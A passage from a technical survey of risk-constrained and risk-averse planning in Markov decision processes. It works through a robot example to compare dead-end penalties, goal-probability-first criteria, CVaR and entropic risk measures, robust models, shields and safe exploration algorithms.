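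A and B form an end component in which the agent can stay forever. As in the collapse, one adds an action "commit" that leads from either state to a new absorbing state, and reaching this state counts as staying forever. Both requirements now concern absorbing targets, so a stationary policy is enough in the enlarged MDP. One solution of the flow equations chooses "leave" in A with probability 3/7 and "stay" with probability 4/7, and commits as soon as it reaches B. The probability p of leaving then satisfies

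p = 3/7 + (4/7) · (1/2) · p,

so p is 0.6, and the agent commits with probability 0.4. In the original MDP there is no such action, and to commit means to choose "stay" at every later visit to A. The agent has to remember only whether it has ever been in B.

Memory is also necessary when a run can continue after reaching a target, because the agent must remember which targets it has visited. One bit per target is enough, but with 50 targets there are 2⁵⁰ possible records. According to Gerlach and colleagues' survey of complexity results, deciding whether some policy visits every target at least once with probability one is PSPACE-hard, so probably no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Deciding whether an agent can visit every target infinitely often with probability one is easier, because the agent only has to reach, with probability one, end components that each contain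 a state from every target set, and the order of its earlier visits doesn't matter.

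## Planning when failure cannot be ruled out, 2005 to 2026

The shortest-path model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability one. The robot has no such policy, because even "always detour" fails in one run out of twenty. If every step costs 1 until the robot reaches the goal, a failed run accumulates cost forever. Every policy therefore has infinite expected cost, and the criterion treats a risk of 0.05 the same as a risk of 0.99. The linear programs avoided this by no longer counting steps after a failure. Without a risk limit, however, this favors policies that fail quickly, because a robot that breaks down in its first step has the shortest expected time.

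Two practical remedies date from 2005. Geibel and Wysotzki proposed a limit on the probability of entering a dangerous state, and Bonet and Geffner's planning software let users cap the cost of every state. A more systematic theory came from Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*. They distinguish three cases:

- the agent knows its starting state and can avoid every dead end from there;
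- the agent cannot be sure of avoiding dead ends, but entering one has a finite price;
- the agent cannot be sure of avoiding dead ends, and the price is infinite.

When dead ends are avoidable, the shortest-path criterion still works from the starting state, but ordinary value iteration fails because it updates every state and the values of dead ends grow forever. Heuristic search avoids this problem by starting with underestimates of all costs and updating only the states that the policy with the lowest estimated cost can reach. If that policy leads to a dead end, each update raises the dead end's estimated cost until another route has a lower estimate and the search switches to it. Some standard versions need a small change because they keep updating a dead end until its value converges, which never happens.

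### Giving up for a price

Kolobov and colleagues illustrate a finite penalty for failure with someone who has an expensive concert ticket but remembers only on the day of the concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular flight is much cheaper, but a missed connection would mean missing the concert. The regular flight is the sensible choice because missing the concert loses only the price of the ticket.

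The obvious model charges a penalty D on entering a dead end and then stops. It has an odd consequence. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of that state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the action costs 10.1 and the state costs 100.1, while a dead end costs 100. A planner that minimizes cost therefore ranks the dead end above a state from which the goal is still reachable. A larger penalty D removes the paradox from this MDP, but for every D there is another MDP in which it appears.

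Kolobov and colleagues' repair is to let the agent give up in any state and pay D. The optimality equation becomes

v(s) = min{D, minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)]}.

In the example, the agent now gives up at once, and the state costs 100, the same as a dead end. This is reasonable if reaching the goal is worth 100, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching it is then worth only 10, which is less than the action costs. Giving up works like an extra action that leads to the goal at a cost of D. Every state therefore has a guaranteed way to finish, and the problem is an ordinary shortest-path problem again. Value iteration converges from any starting values, and nobody has to identify the dead ends beforehand, because their values converge to D.

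If each of the robot's steps costs 1, it gives up at Start when D is below 2.86. On the ramp, where it is closer to the goal, it gives up only when D is below 1.43. It always crosses when D is between 2.86 and 33.3, and always takes the detour when D is above 33.3. This upper threshold is the price of risk from the linear program.

The method's weakness is that D controls the goal probability only indirectly. Kolobov and colleagues describe an agent with two actions. The first costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while the second costs 1 and has an equal chance of reaching the goal or a dead end. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an algorithm may return either, even though the second fails half the time.

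### Goal probability first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues assign failure an infinite cost when it means death, as it does for climbers on Mount Everest. They rank policies by the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. They average this cost over successful runs only, because including failed runs would make it infinite.

Their algorithm has two stages. It first computes P(s), the largest goal probability from each state, and deletes the dead ends and every action that does not attain this maximum. It then replaces each remaining transition probability with

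p(s′ | s, a) · P(s′) / P(s).

By Bayes' rule, the new transition probability is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, given that the run eventually succeeds. These probabilities add up to one, and the new MDP has no dead ends, so solving it as a shortest-path problem gives the least cost of a successful run.

For the robot, P(Start) is 0.95 and P(Ramp) is 0.89. Crossing from Start gives only 0.89, so the algorithm deletes that action. The detour's probability of reaching the goal becomes 0.19/0.95 = 0.2, and its probability of staying at Start remains 0.8. A successful run takes 1/0.2 = 5 steps on average.

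A sufficiently large finite penalty gives the same policies. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every MDP in their class has a threshold above which this holds, but they know of no principled way to find it in advance. For the robot, the threshold is 33.3. Kolobov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 problems from planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500, chosen by inspecting the problems, gave the right policy every time and was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. Raising the penalty to 500 million increased the time by a factor of at most 1.5. This speed depended on heuristics that recognised most dead ends immediately. Without these heuristics, the time rose by orders of magnitude, because the algorithm had to raise each dead end's cost step by step.

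The two-stage method was slowest relative to the other method when the agent could reach the goal with certainty. It starts from an upper bound on the goal probability, which in this case is 1 everywhere and already correct. But the equation for goal probability can have several solutions, so the algorithm had to examine every reachable state and every action to confirm this one.

*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) applies the same reweighting to a robot on a frozen lake, a slippery grid with holes. Existing software such as Storm finds a policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal, regardless of how long the robot takes to get there. The paper compares Storm's policies with its own on ten representative layouts. On one layout, both policies reached the goal with probability 0.91, but successful runs took 149,358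 steps on average under Storm's policy and 12.9 under the paper's. On another, the two policies were equally fast. Actions such as waiting don't lower the probability of reaching the goal, so the method's first stage keeps them, but the second removes them because they take time. The method needs two calls to standard software and runs in polynomial time.

Averaging over successful runs ignores the cost of failed runs. *Min-cost given max-prob*, which Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed in 2017, also puts goal probability first but counts the cost of a failed run up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains that a give-up action at that point keeps the total cost finite. The two criteria can favour different routes. Suppose two routes both succeed with probability 0.9. On the first, successful runs take 10 steps,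 and failed runs take 1,000 steps before the goal becomes unreachable. On the second, successful runs take 12 steps, and the goal becomes unreachable after one step in failed runs. The average over successful runs favours the first route, by 10 steps to 12. Counting failed runs as well favours the second, by 10.9 steps to 109. Failed runs should be counted if the agent uses fuel or blocks a road during them.

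### A utility for reaching the goal

Both rules let the smallest gain in goal probability outweigh any increase in cost. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, illustrate this with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Walking further upstream before swimming reduces the danger, and there is a bridge 10,000 metres away. Anyone who puts goal probability first must walk to the bridge, even if swimming after half that distance is almost perfectly safe.

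A finite penalty or discounting avoids this. If each step costs 1, a discount factor of γ caps the cost of an endless failure at 1/(1 − γ). With discounting, the robot's detour is better than crossing only if γ is above 0.963. Freire and Delgado prove that, for any two policies with different probabilities of reaching the goal, a large enough penalty selects the one with the higher probability. They also prove that no single penalty or discount factor does so in every MDP.

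Their own criterion, "goals with utility-based semantics", gives a run with total cost C the utility

u(C), plus K if the run reaches the goal,

where u decreases with cost and lies between 0 and 1. If K is greater than 1, every successful run is better than every failed one, however expensive it was. The agent may still accept a lower goal probability P′ in place of P, but only within a bound. At best, all the successful runs of the riskier policy cost nothing, which gives it a utility of P′(1 + K). At worst, the safer policy has a utility of KP. The agent can therefore prefer the riskier policy only if

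P′/P > K/(1 + K).

Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If K is above 89, the agent always chooses the first policy, whatever the costs and the MDP. This is the main advantage over a penalty, whose right value depends on the costs.

The disadvantage is that a stationary policy may no longer be optimal, because the utility lost by taking one more step depends on how much the agent has already spent. With u(C) = 0.8ᶜ and K = 1.1 for the robot, "always detour" has a utility of 1.467 and "always cross" has 1.476. A failed run has a utility of zero because its cost never stops growing. The best policy is to cross at the first step and take the detour from then on, which has a utility of 1.481. By the time the robot slips back from the ramp, most of the benefit of being fast has gone, so reaching the goal matters more.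 Freire and Delgado compute such policies by adding the cost so far to the state, as is done for a budget limit.

Freire and Delgado tested the criterion on a river 5 squares wide and 100 long, where the bridge was a safe route of 201 steps. With K = 1 and u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the goal probability was above 0.96 for all three strengths of current. In the strongest current, though, their policies had a lower goal probability than penalty or discounting policies with the same expected cost. The utility function falls steeply at first and then flattens, so it favours variable costs over certain ones with the same mean. This is risk-seeking, although Freire and Delgado attribute the lower goal probability to risk aversion in the function. A flatter function reduced the gap.

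### The shortest path within a limit on failure

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, again has the designer limit the probability of missing the goal to at most ε. Among policies that meet this limit, Otsubo minimises either the average cost of successful runs or the cost of all runs until they succeed or become hopeless. The MDP does not have to be transient. To make the limit tractable, Otsubo replaces the probability of never reaching the goal with a discounted sum that is always at least as large, so any policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one. Otsubo then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the weights on the cost and the limit. As in the linear programs, a lottery over deterministic policies is optimal, but these policies are not stationary in general.

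In Otsubo's test, a simulated robot had to get past two obstacles with its collision risk limited to 0.05. In 100,000 runs under the safest policy, the robot collided 9 times and reached the goal at an average cost of 19.34. In as many runs under the policy that used the limit, it took a narrower passage more often and collided 3,014 times, but the average cost was about a sixth lower, at 16.10. This collision rate of 0.03 is two fifths below the limit, mostly because the discounted sum overstates the risk by about 0.015 for runs of this length.

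Minimising the average over successful runs can have an unwelcome effect once the agent has some risk to spend. Suppose nine runs in ten reach the goal in 10 steps and the tenth takes 100, so the average is 19. If the agent fails on purpose whenever a run is going to be long, the average over successful runs falls to 10, at a risk of 0.1. The robot has a milder form of this incentive. The following policies all have a risk of 0.08, an expected time of four steps and the same occupation measure:

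| Policy | Average steps of successful runs |
|---|---|
| Draw once: always cross (0.4) or always detour (0.6) | 4.05 |
| Cross with probability 1/7 at each visit to Start | 3.98 |
| Detour for the first four steps, or with probability 0.12 the first five, then always cross | 3.92 |

The last policy is optimal for this criterion because it takes the dangerous route only in runs that are already late, whose failure improves the average. Putting goal probability first rules this out, because deliberate failure would lower that probability. Counting the cost of failed runs also makes the three policies equal again, and Otsubo proves that the optimal policy then does not need to track the cost so far. In another version of the test, hitting the wall led to a cost of 100 per step instead of 1, and the policy optimized with failed runs included stopped hitting the wall.

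The robot's best policy thus depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Best policy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty between 2.86 and 33.3 | Always cross | 0.125 |
| Goal probability first | Always detour | 0.05 |
| Utility 0.8ᶜ, plus 1.1 for the goal | Cross once, then detour | 0.11 |
| Least expected time with a risk of at most 0.08 | Cross with probability 1/7, or a lottery | 0.08 |

A designer who has to justify a particular probability of failure needs the last of these, since it is the only one that takes that probability as an input. The penalty suits failures that have a market price, such as a lost ticket. Putting goal probability first makes sense when no saving could justify more failures, and it has little downside if the safest policy is not much slower than the others.

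### The cost of unlucky runs

All these criteria except the utility use average costs, and an average can hide a few very bad runs. A risk measure, in the financial sense, replaces the average with a number that gives more weight to high costs. The simplest is the value at risk. At the 5% level, it is the smallest cost that at most 5% of runs exceed. For "always detour", 5.5% of runs are unfinished after 13 steps and 4.4% after 14, so the value at risk is 14 steps. This measure ignores how bad the worst runs are. A policy that takes 10 steps in 96% of runs and a million in the rest has a value at risk of 10. *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives an example in which the policy with the lowest value at risk can have an arbitrarily long tail.

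The average value at risk, or conditional value at risk, is the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs, or of any other share t. It equals the smallest value, over all numbers s, of

s + E[max(Y − s, 0)] / t,

where Y is the total cost. The best s is the value at risk. If every step costs 1, the expectation is then the expected number of steps still to come after s steps. For the detour this gives 14 + 0.8¹⁴ × 5 / 0.05 = 18.4 steps. For "always cross" the value at risk is 4 and the average value at risk is 6.

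The formula also shows why optimal policies need memory. For a fixed s, cost up to s adds nothing and any cost beyond it counts in full, so the agent must track its accumulated cost. Once that total exceeds s, only the expected remaining cost matters, and a stationary policy is enough from then on. Meggendorfer uses this to compute exact solutions, but proves that the agent may need memory exponential in the number of states. Meggendorfer found no example where randomising helps and conjectures that deterministic policies are enough.

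Carpin, Chow and Pavone had earlier found an approximate solution for transient MDPs in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016). They stop every run after a fixed number of steps, add the elapsed time and a rounded total cost to the state, and solve a linear program for each of many values of s. Because the MDP is transient, the error from stopping early shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. For the robot, stopping after 31 steps changes the optimal average value at risk at the 5% level by at most 0.1 steps. In their simulated test, a robot could move faster but would get stuck more often. Out of 1,000 runs, 61 took 15 time units or longer under the policy with the lowest expected time, compared with fewer than 30 under the risk-averse policy, which had a higher average time.

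These figures for the robot measure only the time until a run ends, and crossing looks better partly because it fails more often. Suppose each failure also costs 33.3 steps, the penalty at which the two policies have the same expected cost:

| Runs included | Always cross | Always detour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Worst 12.5% | 35.8 | 25.1 |
| Worst 5% | 36.6 | 38.4 |

The detour is better at the 12.5% level because most of its worst runs are only slow, whereas the worst runs for crossing are all failures. At the 5% level, nearly all the runs in both columns are failures, so the measure reflects only how long they took, not that crossing fails two and a half times as often. A designer who uses the average value at risk to control failure should therefore choose a share well above the failure risk of the policies being compared.

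### Exponential costs

The entropic risk measure avoids the need for memory. For a total cost Y and a number b > 0, it is

(1/b) · ln E[exp(bY)].

As b approaches zero, this approaches the expected cost, and a larger b gives more weight to expensive runs. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the costs an agent has already paid multiply the expectation by the same factor whatever it does next. They cannot affect its choice. If w(s) is the smallest possible value of E[exp(bY)] from s, with w equal to 1 in the absorbing states, then

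w(s) = minₐ exp(b · c(s, a)) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · w(s′).

Howard and Matheson derived an equation of this kind in 1972. As *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out, the equation implies that some optimal policy remains optimal for every later part of the problem, which is not true of most other risk measures. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) calls the entropic measure the only one that dynamic programming can decompose in this way. This is true among measures that depend only on the probability distribution of the total cost, if the expectation is counted as the limiting case b = 0.

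Unlike the expected cost, the entropic measure can be infinite in a transient MDP. For "always detour", the time T to absorption satisfies

E[exp(bT)] = 0.2eᵇ / (1 − 0.8eᵇ),

provided that 0.8eᵇ is less than 1, which means that b must be below ln 1.25, or about 0.223. Above that value the exponential grows faster than the probability of a long run shrinks. For "always cross" the limit is about 0.805.

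| b | Always cross | Always detour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2.57 | 6.46 |
| 0.2 | 2.66 | 11.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.71 | infinite |

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) proves the general rule for transient MDPs. The rule uses a matrix of the transition probabilities between non-absorbing states, each multiplied by the exponential of b times the transition's cost. A stationary policy has finite entropic risk only if the spectral radius of this matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. When b = 0, the matrix is Q and the condition is transience. The paper also proves that if the optimal value is finite, some deterministic stationary policy attains it, and that value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming can each find such a policy. Earlier results had required all costs to have the same sign.

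The result does not carry over to discounted problems. Discounting shrinks later costs, which is like lowering b over time, so the optimal policy can change from step to step. Under entropic risk, discounting is also no longer equivalent to a constant probability of stopping. Su and colleagues consider a single state with a cost of 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is always 2, so there is no risk. If the run instead continues with probability 0.9 at each step, the expected total is still 2, but the entropic risk rises with b and becomes infinite at about b = 0.53.

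In practice, b is hard to choose. It depends on the units of cost, so a value that suits costs in euros is a hundred times too large for the same costs in cents. Changing b can also change which policy is better in ways that are hard to foresee. With the failure penalty of 33.3, the robot's entropic risk at b = 0.1 is 17.3 for crossing and 15.0 for the detour. At b = 0.2, it is 25.6 for crossing and 30.3 for the detour. A more cautious robot would therefore switch to crossing, even though crossing fails more often, because the detour's long runs now outweigh its lower risk of failure.

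### Entropic value at risk

Su and colleagues therefore recommend the entropic value at risk, which has a level α, such as 5%, in place of b. It is the smallest value, over all b > 0, of

(1/b) · ln E[exp(bY)] + (1/b) · ln(1/α).

This measure scales with the units of cost and is never below the average value at risk at the same level. To minimise it, one solves the entropic problem for a suitable list of values of b and keeps the best result. Each of these problems has a deterministic stationary solution, so the final policy is of that type too. Su and colleagues describe the measure as a close approximation to the average value at risk, but for the robot it is about 40% higher:

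| Steps until the run ends | Always cross | Always detour |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2.5 | 5 |
| Value at risk, 5% | 4 | 14 |
| Average value at risk, 5% | 6 | 18.4 |
| Entropic value at risk, 5% | 8.3 | 26.3 |

The method was tested on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68, can stop at any time and must stop at 7 units of capital. At α = 0.2 the gambler never bets. At α = 0.4 the gambler bets one unit at a time and stops when only one is left, and at α = 0.9 the bets are larger and sometimes end in ruin. Because the policy is stationary, it is a short table with one bet for each amount of capital.

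Another way to keep policies stationary is to apply a risk measure at every step instead of once to the total. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, replace the expectation in the optimality equation with a risk measure of the step's cost plus the value of the next state. They derive dynamic programming equations for undiscounted problems, such as deciding when a patient should accept a liver transplant. Their results require the model to be "risk-transient", which is a stronger condition than transience. The robot example illustrates the difference, using average value at risk at the 5% level. A robot that takes the detour stays at Start with probability 0.8, so it stays there in all of the worst 5% of outcomes, and the equation v = 1 + v has no finite solution. Crossing has no finite value either, because the robot slips back from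 the ramp with probability 0.2. At the 50% level, crossing has a value of 3.3 steps, but the detour's value is still infinite. Applying the measure at every step amounts to assuming bad luck each time, which is far more pessimistic than considering the worst 5% of whole runs.

Su and colleagues summarise which type of policy is sufficient for each measure:

| Measure of the total cost | Discounted MDP | Transient MDP |
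|---|---|---|
| Expectation | stationary | stationary |
| Entropic risk measure | time-dependent | stationary |
| Entropic value at risk | time-dependent | stationary |
| Value at risk | history-dependent | history-dependent |
| Average value at risk | history-dependent | history-dependent |
| Average value at risk at every step | stationary | stationary |

Both the average and the entropic value at risk are coherent. For costs, this means that they scale with the cost, adding a fixed cost raises them by exactly that amount, higher costs never lower them, and the value for a weighted average of two uncertain costs is never more than the same weighted average of their separate values. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states a theorem that every such measure equals the worst-case expected cost over a set of alternative probability distributions. For the average value at risk at the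 5% level, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the model does. The set for the entropic version contains all of these and more, so it gives higher values. Minimising the average cost of the unluckiest runs is therefore the same as minimising the worst-case expected cost when the model's probabilities may be wrong by up to a given amount.

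## Unknown transition probabilities, 2012 to 2026

So far the designer has known the transition probabilities. An agent can also learn them by trying actions and counting the results, but a robot that breaks during the trials can't learn any more. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most earlier guarantees for exploration ignored this problem. Those guarantees relied on the assumption that the MDP is ergodic, which here means that from every state the agent can reach every other state under some policy. In an ergodic MDP the agent can recover from any mistake, so an algorithm can send it to the states it has visited least. An MDP with an absorbing unsafe state is not ergodic, because the agent can't leave that state. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot continue.

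### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. The agent leaves a home state under an outbound policy, is recalled at a random time, and then follows a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if a single return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability averages over the random outcomes of actions and over a belief, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs the agent might be in. In the terms used so far, home is the goal and 1 − δ is the risk limit.

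They show that three simpler definitions fail:

- Labelling individual states or actions as safe ignores how often the agent uses them. If an action breaks a robot with probability 0.1, one use leaves a 0.9 chance of returning, but endless repetition destroys the robot for certain.
- Requiring a way back in every possible MDP is not enough. If the way back is the upper path in one MDP and the lower path in another, an agent that cannot tell them apart may take the wrong one.
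- Averaging the possible MDPs into one can hide a danger. Suppose a door on the way back is either unlocked or permanently locked, with probability 1/2 each. In the average MDP, every push opens the door with probability 1/2, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home. The true probability is 1/2.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The problem is hard because one return policy has to work in many possible MDPs at once. Suppose the recall comes just after the agent has left home, and the way back passes through 50 junctions, each with a left and a right turn. In each possible MDP, certain turns lead straight home, and an agent that makes none of them reaches a dead end. Finding a plan that succeeds in every possible MDP is then the satisfiability problem of setting 50 variables to true or false so that each of many conditions holds.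 Memory does not help, because an agent with a fixed plan has only one possible history at each junction.

Their approximation uses the average MDP after all, but subtracts a penalty wherever the possible MDPs disagree. If P(s′ | s, a) is the uncertain transition probability and p(s′ | s, a) is its mean, the penalty for one use of action a in state s is the size of

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))],

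where the sum covers all next states s′. The penalised value is never above the true probability of returning. For the door, each of the two outcomes contributes −0.25, so σ is −0.5. The value v of pushing until the door opens then satisfies v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, which gives v = 0. This is a valid lower bound on the true value of 1/2, but a very cautious one. Half the penalty would have given exactly 1/2, and Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found the penalty twice as large as necessary in their grid experiments.

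The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the probability of returning home from each state, which is an ordinary MDP problem.
2. Find the outbound policy that promises the most new information while keeping the average lower bound, including penalties, at or above δ. This is a linear program in the occupation measure, like the ones for risk limits.
3. Take one step, update the belief, and make the current state the new home.

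They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover that explores a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The information gained is the reduction in the entropy of the rover's height map, which measures how uncertain the map is.

| Safety level δ | Information gained | Planning time per step |
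|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest constraint more than doubled what the rover learned. A constraint of 0.98 on the average MDP without penalties did as badly as no constraint. These results come from a single area. The safety level applies to each plan separately, because home moves with the rover. A level of 0.98 therefore does not mean that the rover survives all 15,000 steps with probability 0.98.

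### How errors in the model grow

A designer who has estimated the transition probabilities can compute a policy's risk from them, but small errors add up over a run. For a fixed policy, let r be the true risks and r̂ the risks computed from the estimated model. The true risks satisfy r = c + Qr, where c holds the probabilities of moving directly to the unsafe set. Define the one-step error as

e = c + Qr̂ − r̂.

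This is the true expected future risk after one step, minus the estimated one, when r̂ supplies the risks of the next states. Subtracting r̂ from both sides of the equation for r gives r − r̂ = e + Q(r − r̂), and therefore

r − r̂ = Ne.

Each one-step error thus counts as many times as the agent visits the state where it occurs. Since N**1** is the vector t of expected absorption times,

|r(s) − r̂(s)| ≤ t(s) · max |e|.

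Suppose the robot's detour is estimated, as before, to reach the goal with probability 0.19 and fail with probability 0.01 at each step, but the true values are 0.18 and 0.02. The one-step error at Start is 0.01 and "always detour" takes five steps on average, so the risk rises by 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.10, which exactly matches the bound. The same error on the ramp would raise the risk of "always cross" only from 0.125 to 0.1375, because under that policy the robot visits the ramp 1.25 times on average. If the estimated failure probability for the detour is too low by more than 0.015, crossing is the safer policy.

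The bound also holds with the true and estimated models swapped, so a designer can use the absorption time computed from the estimated model. Risks lie between 0 and 1, so each one-step error is at most η if moving at most η of probability between outcomes turns each action's estimated distribution into the true one. To compute the risk to within 0.01, the designer needs η to be at most 0.002 if the absorption time is 5 steps and 0.00001 if it is 1,000.

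Such accuracy takes many trials. When the true probability of failure is 0.01, a standard error of 0.005 takes about 400 attempts at the detour, and the robot should expect to fail in four of them. No fixed number of attempts is enough for every MDP. Suppose each attempt ends the run with probability q and otherwise changes nothing, and a fraction β of the runs that end do so in failure. The risk is β for every q, but only attempts that end the run provide information about β, and on average these are one in every 1/q. Chang and Bansal note that finite-sample guarantees for reachability therefore depend on a quantity that the learner cannot observe, such as the smallest transition probability.

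### Planning for the worst plausible model

The cautious response is to plan for the worst model that is compatible with the data. An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability in place of a single number. A robust MDP allows any set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions for each state and action. One imagines an adversary who picks from these sets, so the least guaranteed risk satisfies

v(s) = minₐ max [p(unsafe) + Σ p(s′) · v(s′)],

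where the maximum is over the distributions p in 𝒫(s, a) and the sum covers the non-absorbing states.

With intervals, the maximum is easy to find by giving every outcome its lowest allowed probability and then assigning the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest outcome. Suppose the designer knows each of the detour's three probabilities to within 0.01. The lowest values for staying at Start, reaching the goal and failing are 0.79, 0.18 and 0, which leaves 0.03. Failure gets 0.02, its maximum, and staying gets the other 0.01. The worst distribution is therefore 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the guaranteed risk of "always detour" is 0.10. With the same margins on the ramp, "always cross" has a guaranteed risk of 0.1375. The detour meets a risk limit of 0.1 under every plausible model. No policy is guaranteed to meet a limit of 0.08, although under the estimated probabilities the robot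 could meet it and still cross sometimes.

The intervals must not let the adversary prevent absorption. If the interval for the probability of staying at Start included 1, the adversary could hold the robot there forever, and the MDP would no longer be transient under every plausible model.

The equation assumes that the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, which can be too pessimistic. If the wind makes either the ramp or the detour more dangerous, depending on its direction, the adversary makes both more dangerous at once. Moldovan and Abbeel instead allowed the uncertainties to be correlated, so that an agent can learn about an action before trying it, for example by seeing a slope from a distance. They also doubted that the robust method published by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005 could limit risk while maximising another objective. The flow equations that do both in a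 known MDP require a single set of probabilities, but the worst probabilities for risk may differ from the worst ones for the other objective.

### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action a learning agent proposes and blocks any whose computed risk is too high. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built shields for simulated autonomous vehicles to prevent collisions with other road users, and extended one type of shield to handle delayed observations.

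The computed risk of an action usually assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that behaves less safely can exceed the threshold even if the shield approves every action it takes. For the robot at Start, the computed risk is 0.05 for the detour and 0.11 for crossing. A shield with a threshold of 0.11 allows both actions at every visit, so the robot can cross every time, with a risk of 0.125. The gap can be much larger in longer tasks. Suppose a task has 50 stages, each with a careful action that never fails and a quick one that fails with probability 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 lets the agent choose the quick action at every stage, and its risk over the whole run is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39.

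A shield can prevent this by tracking how much of the risk limit is left. If the robot starts with a limit of 0.11 and crosses, a return to Start leaves it with 0.05, because 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. The shield then allows only the detour.

Another solution is to restrict the agent's actions before it starts learning. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) first compute permissive strategies, which can allow several actions in a state as long as every way of choosing among them is safe. The agent then learns the lowest-cost policy that uses only these actions. With a risk limit of 0.11, a permissive strategy without memory has to forbid crossing, since allowing it once would mean allowing it always. In their setting, the agent has to learn only the costs. If a shield or permissive strategy is computed from estimated probabilities, the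 errors in those estimates carry over, multiplied by the expected length of a run.

One can also limit the number of risky decisions. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses samples to guarantee, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, that a system reaches a target set within K steps without leaving the safe region. The system then stays in the target set, so the guarantee covers all later times. With ε = 0.01 and K = 50, this lower bound is only 0.61, the same as for the agent that is quick at every stage.

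### Exploring from a known safe area

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies a simpler kind of uncertainty, in which the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if some measurable quantity, such as the slope of the ground, stays on the right side of a threshold. The agent starts in a small area it knows to be safe. Because the quantity varies smoothly from state to state, the agent can learn about states it has not visited from measurements taken nearby. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, turns the noisy measurements into an estimate and a confidence interval for every state.

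The algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the area it may visit only if

- the confidence intervals show that the state is safe;
- the agent can reach it in one step from the current area;
- the agent can return from it to the current area through safe states.

Within this area, the agent goes to the most uncertain state whose measurement might enlarge the area. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee covers the whole run, unlike the one for the earlier Mars rover. Checking safety separately from the ability to return also avoids solving a large linear program at each step.

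In their test, a simulated rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. In 525 iterations it covered over 80% of the area it could safely reach. The rover soon got stuck when it ignored the need to return, and it drove over the edge of a crater when it ignored the slope limit.

The experiment, however, used much narrower intervals than the proof does. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of a factor βₜ. With δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula makes βₜ larger than 200,000 by iteration 525, but the experiment set it to 2, which made the intervals more than 300 times narrower at that point. Turchetta and colleagues explain that they chose this value to aim for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the assumed smoothness of the terrain to make the rover both safe and effective. The experiment therefore supports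 the method as a practical heuristic more than it supports the theorem.

Exploring the entire safe area can also waste time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proposes a test for when to stop. The algorithm assigns the highest plausible reward to every state that might be safe but is not yet known to be. If the best policy under these rewards stays within the area known to be safe, looking for more safe states cannot improve it.

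### Learning within a risk limit

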